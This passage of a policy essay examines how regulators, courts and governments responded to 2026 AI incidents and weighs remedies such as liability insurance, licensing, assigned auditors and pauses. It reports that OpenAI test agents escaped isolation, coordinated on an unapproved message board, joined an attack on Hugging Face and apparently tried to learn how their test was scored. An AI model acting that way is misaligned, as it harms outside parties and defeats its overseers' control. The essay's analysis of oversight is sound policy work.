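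A spokesperson for the office said the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That limit is sensible, because the office would learn little from a mass of reports about minor errors, such as an agent filling in the wrong web form. But a threshold of death or injury also excludes most of the warnings that come before a death. Hospitals and airlines collect reports of near misses to catch such warnings.

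Even when an incident qualifies for reporting under SB 53, the public will learn little about it. The law exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the state will not begin publishing anonymized yearly summaries until 2027. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

State Senator Scott Wiener believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. He has an interest in saying so, as the bill's author and because he was running for Congress, but the bill would also have required yearly outside audits, which SB 53 does not. OpenAI opposed SB 1047. After the hack, it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

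SB 53 may be easier to enforce over missing documents. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI may have broken the law by releasing new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the group is right, the attorney general could prove the violation just by comparing what OpenAI promised with what it published. The penalty would be at most $1 million per violation, but a judgment would establish that a company is bound by its own safety framework.

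### What METR was allowed to ask

The state could not require a report, so the best outside account of the hack came from people OpenAI chose to let in. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own.

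Researchers whom OpenAI gave access found that about 1,200 agents, which the company had meant to keep apart, had used a message board that nobody had approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. No regulator has published anything as informative about the incident. OpenAI deserves some credit for admitting researchers who were likely to embarrass it. They say that, apart from the removals noted in the report, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions.

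The conditions were still strict. The investigation covered only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, the researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how extensive the security failures were or how well the company had investigated and fixed them. The report therefore explains the agents' behavior in detail but does not cover the managers' behavior, which is mostly what the dispute over OpenAI's carelessness is about.

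METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that investigators would examine, among other things, whether particular training runs had taught the models to misbehave and whether the developer's planned fixes would address that. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it suggests starting with narrower ones to establish the basic facts.

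In American air crash investigations, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand records and testimony even if the airline objects to the scope. If the airline could rule out questions about maintenance, investigators could miss a maintenance failure that caused the crash.

### California's lawsuit

State attorneys general had stronger powers to get information from OpenAI. About a month after the hack, a coalition of them demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30. He sued the OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls on November 16.

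The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The two sides may count incidents differently. If the state's account is roughly right, investigators learned through a subpoena of more than 50 incidents that OpenAI had left out of months of voluntary disclosures.

Bonta claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, by misleading people about its safety. He also claims that the way OpenAI develops models is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. Neither law mentions AI. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

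OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the company also points to the technical reports it published and the safeguards it strengthened. The reply has some force, since Anthropic's agents have misbehaved too and a company that publishes its failures gives prosecutors evidence to use against it. But it does not answer the claim of deception, because a company can mislead the public about a problem even if its competitors have the same problem.

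The penalties could be very small or very large, depending on how courts count violations. The law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000, about four minutes of OpenAI's revenue. But courts can also count violations by how often a company repeated a misleading claim. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty on that basis against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of surgical mesh. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender profits from the practices, though there may be few if the company is losing money.

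A court order would matter more than the money because it could require OpenAI to isolate its tests properly. If the company didn't comply, the court could hold it in contempt, a sanction that voluntary accords lack. It is uncertain whether Bonta can get an order, because judges disagree about how broadly public nuisance law applies. Local governments in California used it to get $305 million from paint companies for removing old lead paint, but the case began in 2000 and didn't settle until 2019. Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply it to opioid marketing.

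Other states are also using ordinary law. On June 1, before any of the summer's incidents had become public, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally over what ChatGPT had said to its users. The grounds include negligence, strict liability, deceptive practices and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). By November, at least eight states were suing over harm to children or dangerous advice.

Hugging Face would have a simpler negligence case than most others harmed by AI, because OpenAI has admitted that its agents carried out the attack and there are detailed records of what they did. But damages based on the cost of cleaning up after five datasets would not deter a company of OpenAI's size.

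### Deadlines in New York and fines in Europe

New York's RAISE Act takes effect at the start of 2027, so it does not cover any of these incidents. It requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours after they determine that one occurred, creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. In most other ways it follows California's law closely, so it too might not cover a hack that injures nobody.

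The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3% would be about $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

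The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, also gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving one of their most capable models, even if nobody was hurt. A hack like the one in July could therefore be reportable to the EU but not to California, OpenAI's home state.

However, the attack happened a few weeks before the Commission's powers began, and those powers are untested. The AI Act is written mainly for models on the European market, and at least one of the models in the attack was still unreleased, so OpenAI could contest whether the act covered it. The Commission would then have to decide how hard to press an American company during other disputes with Washington.

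### "Not optional"

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, government personnel chief Scott Kupor, and Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael.

Five days later, after Anthropic disclosed the false tip and the visa applications, the four issued a statement. They wrote that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm, and that this "is not optional." VandeHei and Allen call it a "striking assertion of federal authority" so soon after the president endorsed a voluntary system.

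The statement cites no statute or other legal basis, and there is no obvious one. It mentions a memorandum of understanding with the companies, apparently the White House Accord, which Trump called only morally binding, and it names no penalty. An American president can impose a legal duty on private companies only if Congress or the Constitution has given him the power.

Some existing federal laws come close to covering AI incidents. A 2022 statute provides for operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks, but it is aimed at the organizations that suffer an attack, not the one whose software carried it out. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which administers the statute, has no visible role in the White House AI task force (Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). In 2023, President Biden issued an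 order under the Defense Production Act that made developers report safety test results. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, but he could issue a similar order. Ferguson's Federal Trade Commission can also order companies to answer questions and sue them for deceiving customers.

The administration could probably turn much of its demand into law, but it has shown little sign of wanting to. When the accord was signed, the vice president spoke of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on October 15. It has 120 days from that date, until mid-February, to decide how the government should handle the technology, and Michael is building a system for companies to report hacks and other problems (Stan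 (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

Companies may well comply anyway, because the government buys their products and had already tried to cut Anthropic off over a different dispute. Anthropic published its own report on the incidents within hours of the statement. But nobody has defined an "incident," so a developer cannot tell whether it has to report minor mistakes, such as an agent booking the wrong meeting room. Without a definition, an administration can also overlook a hack by a company it favors while punishing other companies for trivial errors.

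### Federal attempts to override the states

The same statement told companies to cooperate with state law enforcement, although the administration has spent much of its term trying to stop states from regulating AI. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, so Congress could cancel SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a large budget bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In an executive order that December, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. In March 2026 the White House again asked Congress for a single national standard.

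An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the states' laws stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress acts. By September the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law, Mission Local noted. In November, Ziosi was still advising California on how to implement SB 53, including by making sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents. Democrats won control of Congress that month, so Congress is less likely to override state laws on the administration's terms, though it could still do so in a bargain that includes a strong national law.

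There is a good argument for one national reporting rule, because a developer should not have to compare deadlines in California, New York and Illinois before reporting an incident. The argument is weaker while Congress has no rule to replace the state ones.

A federal override might also do less than its supporters hope. The proposed 2025 ban would have exempted general laws that treat AI like anything else, and Bonta relied on such laws. If Congress cancelled SB 53 on similar terms, most of the case against OpenAI would remain.

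### Slow to find out, quick to respond

Critics can reasonably see these incidents as proof that institutions are not ready. Officials in Canberra, Philadelphia and Washington learned what had happened from the companies responsible. California had passed a law to deal with such incidents but found that it did not apply. The investigators who understood the agents best had promised not to ask about the company. The White House asserted an obligation but could not find a statute that imposed it.

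In defense of institutions, their response to the summer's incidents was fast compared with their response to smoking. No state sued the tobacco companies until Mississippi did in 1994, 30 years after the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. California sued OpenAI less than four months after the company admitted the hack. By then outside researchers had published a report, legislators had held a hearing and a subpoena had produced new facts. Institutions seldom have a law ready for a new hazard, so they usually begin with old laws and improvised inquiries.

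The comparison is partly fair, but it makes the states look better than they should, because Mississippi faced an industry that denied everything, while OpenAI had already confessed. Filing is also the quick part of a lawsuit, as the lead paint case shows. At the rate METR measured in November, AI time horizons would have more than doubled between OpenAI's admission and the filing, and a trial is probably still far off.

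The two readings mostly describe different stages of the same events. Public bodies were poor at detecting incidents but reasonably quick to respond once incidents had been detected. Bonta could ask OpenAI for its list of incidents because Hugging Face had caught one of them and OpenAI had acknowledged it. If the agents had picked a target that noticed nothing, and OpenAI had kept quiet, he would have had no reason to send a subpoena.

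That matters less for small harms, which leave time to investigate afterwards. All four incidents did little harm. Australia, for example, lost some file names. They are weak evidence of how the same institutions would cope if an agent did serious damage before anyone outside the company knew it had escaped. SB 53 would apply in that case, and if lives were in imminent danger, the developer would have to report within 24 hours of discovering the incident.

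## Remedies and the premise each one answers

Most proposals for governing frontier AI would make only one of the argument's four premises false. A public laboratory would remove AI from the control of profit-seekers. Strict liability would bring developers' interests closer to the public's. Licenses and outside inspectors would make restraints harder to drop under pressure, and a pause would give institutions time to prepare. A remedy can achieve its aim without solving the problem. For example, a fund that paid every American a share of OpenAI's profits would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face.

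### Putting someone else in charge

Governments could pay for frontier models themselves and decide what to build. The usual example is CERN, the physics laboratory that a group of mostly European states funds. Three OpenAI leaders suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that major governments could set up a project that many existing developers would join. Gans thinks lasting safety requires a global public project. A single project has no rival to beat, so it has less reason to cut its precautions, but that advantage disappears if one serious developer stays outside.

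Money is less of an obstacle than it looks. The $70 billion that Anthropic has to pay within a year is about 40 times CERN's annual budget, but less than a tenth of annual US military spending. Speed is a bigger problem. Seven partners agreed in 2006 to build ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, and its managers do not expect research to begin until 2034.

Officials also have aims of their own. When the Trump administration wanted to use Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose, the company could refuse. A national laboratory would have nobody who could do that. Defenders of an international project reply that its members could require one another's consent, so no government could turn the model against its opponents. This is a good answer, but it doesn't apply to a national laboratory, and each additional veto would slow the international project down.

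Taking a public stake in AI companies would be quicker than replacing them. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders published a bill that would give the public half ownership of the leading AI companies, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax in shares, which a public fund would hold and could not sell. The president would appoint the fund's seven-member board, subject to Senate confirmation. Sanders wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful uses of AI.

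Cappelletti (2026), in *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*, reports that Sanders expects a fund of nearly $7 trillion. It would spend up to 5% of its value each year, and Sanders estimates that people would at first receive about $1,000 each. The money is supposed to come from dividends, which most of the companies involved can't yet afford. To pay out 5% of its value, Anthropic would have to give its shareholders about $88 billion a year, which is more than it would earn in annual revenue at the third quarter's rate.

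The fund's votes would matter more than its dividends, but they would create a conflict of interest. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would gain major control over the companies and a reason to make sure they never fail. If a safety rule cut their share prices by 10%, the fund would lose about $700 billion. The bill bans using the fund for bailouts, but it cannot stop a president from considering share prices when deciding whether to approve a rule.

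Norway shows that a state can own and regulate the same industry. It owns 67% of the oil company Equinor, while a separate agency regulates offshore safety. But when Mark Thurber, David Hults and Patrick Heller compared oil-producing countries in 2011, they found that separating these roles worked best where institutions were already strong. If critics are right that institutions are weak, replacing profit-seeking owners with the state is risky.

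### Making harm expensive

Strict liability would make a developer pay for certain harms even if it had been careful, and compulsory insurance would ensure there was money to pay the victims. In the earlier limited-liability example, insuring the full $10 trillion would cost $50 billion, enough to make the firm cancel a release that would earn it $20 billion.

A firm that pays for all the harm from a release but keeps little of the benefit will be too cautious, so canceling could be a mistake. If the firm kept only 2.2% of the benefits, canceling would lose society about $900 billion in benefits to avoid $50 billion in expected harm. Supporters can reply that most firms would look for a safeguard that lowered the premium before canceling a release. Those firms would then cancel only the releases that nobody could make safe at a reasonable price, though some of those would still have been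 worth making.

No insurer could cover $10 trillion, so any real scheme would cover only part of the harm. American nuclear power has worked this way since 1957. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of cover. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Congress decides who pays for anything beyond that. By the Japanese government's estimates, the Fukushima disaster will cost roughly ten times as much as the American pool could pay. But even partial cover gives an insurer a reason to inspect the reactor and charge a careless operator more.

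The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way to make developers pay for the risk of disasters that would bankrupt them, while they can still pay. After a smaller accident, a court would add punitive damages for the disaster that the same conduct might have caused. If a jury found that the security failures behind the Hugging Face attack had carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of $10 trillion in harm, OpenAI would owe $1 billion on top of the cost of the cleanup.

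Nobody knows how to calculate a risk such as 1 in 10,000, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual loss. A legislature could set a fine instead, but somebody would still have to estimate the risk. Even a rough estimate might improve on the present system, under which a developer pays almost nothing for a near miss.

### The windfall clause

Developers could also promise the public part of their profits. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that they do this early, before anyone has a serious prospect of profits so large that only a transformation of the economy could produce them. What a company owes would depend on its profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket:

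| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share of that profit the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

If gross world product is $120 trillion, close to its present level, the first $120 billion of yearly profit is exempt. A company with a profit of $2 trillion would owe 1% of the next $1,080 billion, which is $10.8 billion, and 20% of the remaining $800 billion, which is $160 billion. The clause takes less than a 5% shareholding would receive until profits become enormous:

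| Yearly profit | Owed under the clause | Received by a 5% shareholder if the company pays out all its profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing | $5 billion |
| $500 billion | $3.8 billion | $25 billion |
| $2 trillion | $171 billion | $100 billion |
| $5 trillion | $771 billion | $250 billion |

The promise costs little in expectation when such profits are unlikely. This also makes it easier to defend in American courts, which judge a corporate gift by what it seemed likely to cost when the company agreed to it. In 2026 the same reasoning counts against the clause, because investors who value Anthropic at $1.75 trillion evidently expect large profits. Directors who signed now would be giving away expected profits that their shareholders had paid for.

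An alternative is to tax the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues grant that taxation might be better overall, but a clause needs only the consent of individual companies, not a majority in a legislature. It can also send money abroad, to people who lose their jobs to AI in countries that can't tax the developer. They worry more that companies would escape the promise through loopholes or creative accounting. A developer might, for instance, book its profits in a subsidiary that never signed. Careful drafting would close some of these gaps but would not stop a company determined to break its promise.

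### Three offers of shares

By October 2026, two developers' chief executives and one developer were offering shares instead. VandeHei and Allen compare the offers by who would control the wealth:

| | Anthropic | Elon Musk | Sam Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Offer** | 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund | One SpaceX share for every child in America in 2027 | 5% of OpenAI for the US government |
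| **Rough value** | $88 billion at the November share sale | $10.5 billion, or about $145 per child | $25 billion at OpenAI's October 2025 value |
| **Who would control the wealth** | Anthropic, which owns the fund | The children and their families | The government |
| **What remains uncertain** | Stockholders had to approve it | Musk has not explained how it would work | Congress would probably have to approve it |

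Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might donate large sums to charities or pay particular groups directly, but it is not allowed to spend its Anthropic shares on lobbying or political donations. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that about 20% of the company's shares are meant for the public good, including the founders' and employees' pledges. This is a large gift, but Anthropic decides what counts as the public good.

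Unlike the windfall clause, all three offers would be worth something even if AI never transformed the economy, but none would give the public much say over how a company builds AI. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats sharing profits as only one of several meanings of making AI democratic, and companies can easily share profits without sharing control. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4% just after the listing. Yet those shares carry no vote on general matters, and the founders' special share outvotes all the others.

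In 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel without a seat on the board. The same year it obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that pays no dividend but lets the president veto steps such as moving the headquarters. A golden share in OpenAI, with a veto over dangerous models, would protect people from a reckless release better than 5% of the profits would, but it would also let a president block a model that criticized him.

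Sharing the gains can make the public less willing to use the control it has. Alaska, the model for Altman's fund, has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, and politicians who try to cut the dividend have often regretted it. People who receive similar payments from AI might vote against a rule that lowered those payments. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, also sees a possible conflict for the government, which would be both shareholder and regulator.

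There are still good reasons to share the gains, since the public bears some of the risk and many people may lose work. Sharing may also reduce the danger in the special case where rival developers own stakes in each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take more precautions when they care less about who wins, and Google, which owns part of Anthropic, would profit from Anthropic's success. But competition authorities have reason to worry about such stakes, because a company that competes less on speed may also do so on price.

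### Licenses and inspectors

Shareholders and courts can sometimes hold a company to its mission, but a license would require the company to get permission before dropping a restraint. Licensing matters most when nobody is sure whether a product is safe. In 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence without having to prove that the drug was dangerous. By the time the company gave up, thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries.

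Three of OpenAI's leaders proposed something similar in 2023, with audits, safety tests and limits on deployment for any project above a high threshold of capability. Companies below the threshold would be exempt from licensing. One of the three, Greg Brockman, has since become a prominent backer of a political network that wants light regulation. OpenAI's official position has stayed closer to the 2023 proposal. In September 2026 the company called for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

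Licensing works badly if the agency has to rely on the applicant for technical knowledge. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes. An agency could charge license fees to pay for its own engineers, as the Food and Drug Administration has done for drug reviewers since 1992. It would still need several years to build a staff.

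California is trying to build up outside expertise. Under two laws that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, the state will designate independent verification organizations and keep a register of AI auditors, Xinhua reports. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the laws cover, which assess whether a company has the internal controls it needs to comply with state law. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that a separate Californian system would add to the confusion while national and international standards were still developing. That is a fair complaint about paperwork, but waiting for standards can delay regulation, and it contributed to Europe's decision to postpone its rules for high-risk AI by a year or more.

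Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares third-party AI auditors to financial accountants. But accountants can depend financially on the companies they audit. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning more from consulting for the company than from auditing it. AI evaluators have a milder version of this problem. Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used $400,000 worth of AI tokens, and that OpenAI paid for them.

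An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator and tested a different system on a random half of the factories in their study. The regulator assigned each one an auditor, paid the auditor from a common pool and had others recheck some of the readings. Their auditors became about 80% less likely to report a dirty factory as clean, and the factories polluted less. California could do the same with its register by assigning auditors at random and charging developers a common fee.

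### Regulators that compete

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a larger role for private bodies. In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and licenses several private regulators. Each developer has to buy the services of one. The regulators write detailed rules, check whether developers follow them and penalize those that don't. They can compete on cost and on better methods, such as software that monitors agents around the clock. They aren't supposed to compete on how much safety they deliver, because the government sets that level and can withdraw their licenses.

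Private regulators could match the salaries developers pay engineers, which most governments cannot do. But companies might choose the most lenient regulator. European makers of medical devices have long chosen and paid the private bodies that approve their products. One such body, TÜV Rheinland, approved the quality system of the French company PIP, which was filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. French inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010, after surgeons noticed an unusual number of ruptures.

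Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would watch the results and remove bad regulators. This works for frequent accidents but not for rare disasters. Suppose a good regulator's clients run a 0.5% risk of catastrophe with each release, and a bad one's run a 5% risk. After ten releases, the good regulator has a 95% chance of a clean record, and the bad one still has a 60% chance. The government would have little reason to remove either before a catastrophe happened. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) concedes that the model will not work in all circumstances, and it seems likely to struggle with catastrophic risk.

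*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* builds on the same idea but makes joining voluntary. Private bodies would hold participating developers to a higher standard of care, and in return the law would protect those developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Developers would value that protection only if they expected to lose such lawsuits, so the plan depends on strong liability law.

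### Pausing until something is ready

A pause would slow AI development to give institutions time to catch up. In March 2023 an open letter asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no major developer did. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced xAI less than four months later.

A pause of fixed length also ends whether or not developers or governments are ready. A conditional pause lasts until they have met some requirement. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in." Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The statement does not specify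 who would judge whether scientists agreed, which a government would have to settle first.

Biologists have observed a conditional pause before. In 1974, a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Scientists complied, agreed on precautions at a meeting in Asilomar, California, the next year, and then resumed most of the work. But few laboratories could do the experiments, and hardly any had investors expecting a return.

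Where money is at stake, somebody has to punish cheating. In the two-firm game, when L = 1, a firm gains $1 billion by pressing on if its rival holds back, and $3 billion if its rival presses on too. A $2 billion fine would therefore keep two cautious firms cautious, but it would not persuade either to hold back while the other pressed on. A fine above $3 billion would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. The game's figures are invented, but California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is tiny beside any of these amounts.

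National fines don't reach foreign rivals, so a lasting pause would need an international agreement. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that developers could agree to limit how fast AI's abilities grow each year, backed by an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency that would inspect large projects, require audits and restrict deployment. Tracking computing power and energy use would help, because few factories make advanced chips and large data centers are hard to hide. But inspectors would have to keep lowering any limit on computing power, because a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency compounds to about 240-fold in five years.

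### The case against delay

Pausing AI development can also lead to deaths by delaying new medical treatments. Suppose more advanced AI would save a million lives a year through such treatments, and an AI disaster would kill 100 million people. A one-year pause would then have to cut the chance of disaster by more than one percentage point to save more lives than it lost. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't justify the pause on these figures, but someone who puts it at 10% and thinks a year of safety work would remove a quarter of it can, because that is a cut of 2.5 points. Much of the disagreement about pausing is about how large the risk is and how much of it a pause would remove.

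The pause would also sacrifice less if it covered only models more capable than today's best. Hospitals and laboratories could keep using existing AI, and most still have much to gain from it.

A pause could also put less careful developers in front. If American companies stopped for a year while a Chinese competitor six months behind kept working, the competitor would finish the year six months ahead. Supporters reply that a leader can safely pause for about as long as its lead, and that a longer pause should bind everyone. Another problem is that if factories kept making chips during the pause, developers could train a much larger model the day it ended, and institutions would face a sudden jump instead of steady progress. An agreement that covered chips would reduce the jump but cost more.

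The last objection is that enforcing a pause could give the enforcer too much power. OpenAI's leaders argued that stopping superintelligence would need "something like a global surveillance regime," and that even this might fail. The country controlling the inspectors might exempt its own secret project and emerge with the only superintelligence. Nuclear inspections partly answer this objection, because inspectors track uranium without monitoring private communications, and AI inspectors could similarly track chips instead of people. But as training becomes more efficient, they would have to monitor ever smaller data centers, so a short pause threatens freedom much less than one that lasts for decades.

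### What each remedy needs from the state

Several of these remedies need the same abilities that critics think public institutions lack:

| Remedy | What it needs from public institutions | What to expect if they are weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Public laboratory** | Competent managers and independent checks on them | Officials direct AI with no one to stop them |
| **Government shareholding** | A regulator that ignores share prices | The state protects its investment |
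| **Liability with compulsory insurance** | Courts, and a check that each developer has a policy | Useful for harms that insurers can cover |
| **Windfall clause or share pledge** | Courts that enforce contracts | People share the gains, but the danger remains |
| **Licenses** | Testers who can judge a developer's evidence | Automatic approval or needless bans |
| **Randomly assigned auditors** | A register, a common fund and spot checks | Useful if auditors know the technology |
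| **Regulatory market** | Measurable results and the will to remove bad regulators | Companies choose the most lenient |
| **International pause** | Inspectors, cooperation between rival states and a test for ending it | Secret projects, or a pause that never ends |

Licensing is the clearest example of a circular remedy. It would give a government the authority to stop a dangerous model, but the government would first need to understand the model, and a country with that understanding would already be well on the way to readiness.

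Officials need much less technical knowledge to require insurance or assign auditors than to license developers. An official can check that a developer has a policy without knowing how its model works, and Gujarat's regulator improved its audits by changing who chose and paid the auditors. Both remedies also train people outside the companies to examine frontier AI, and a licensing agency could later hire them.

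That sequence takes years, and advocates of a pause doubt there is time for it. But a pause that binds rivals faces the same circularity, because it needs inspectors from its first day. The most practical early version of a pause may be narrow, such as an American law that bars developers from using a new model to build its successor until an assigned auditor has checked their security. Foreign developers could continue, so the pause could safely last only as long as the American lead.
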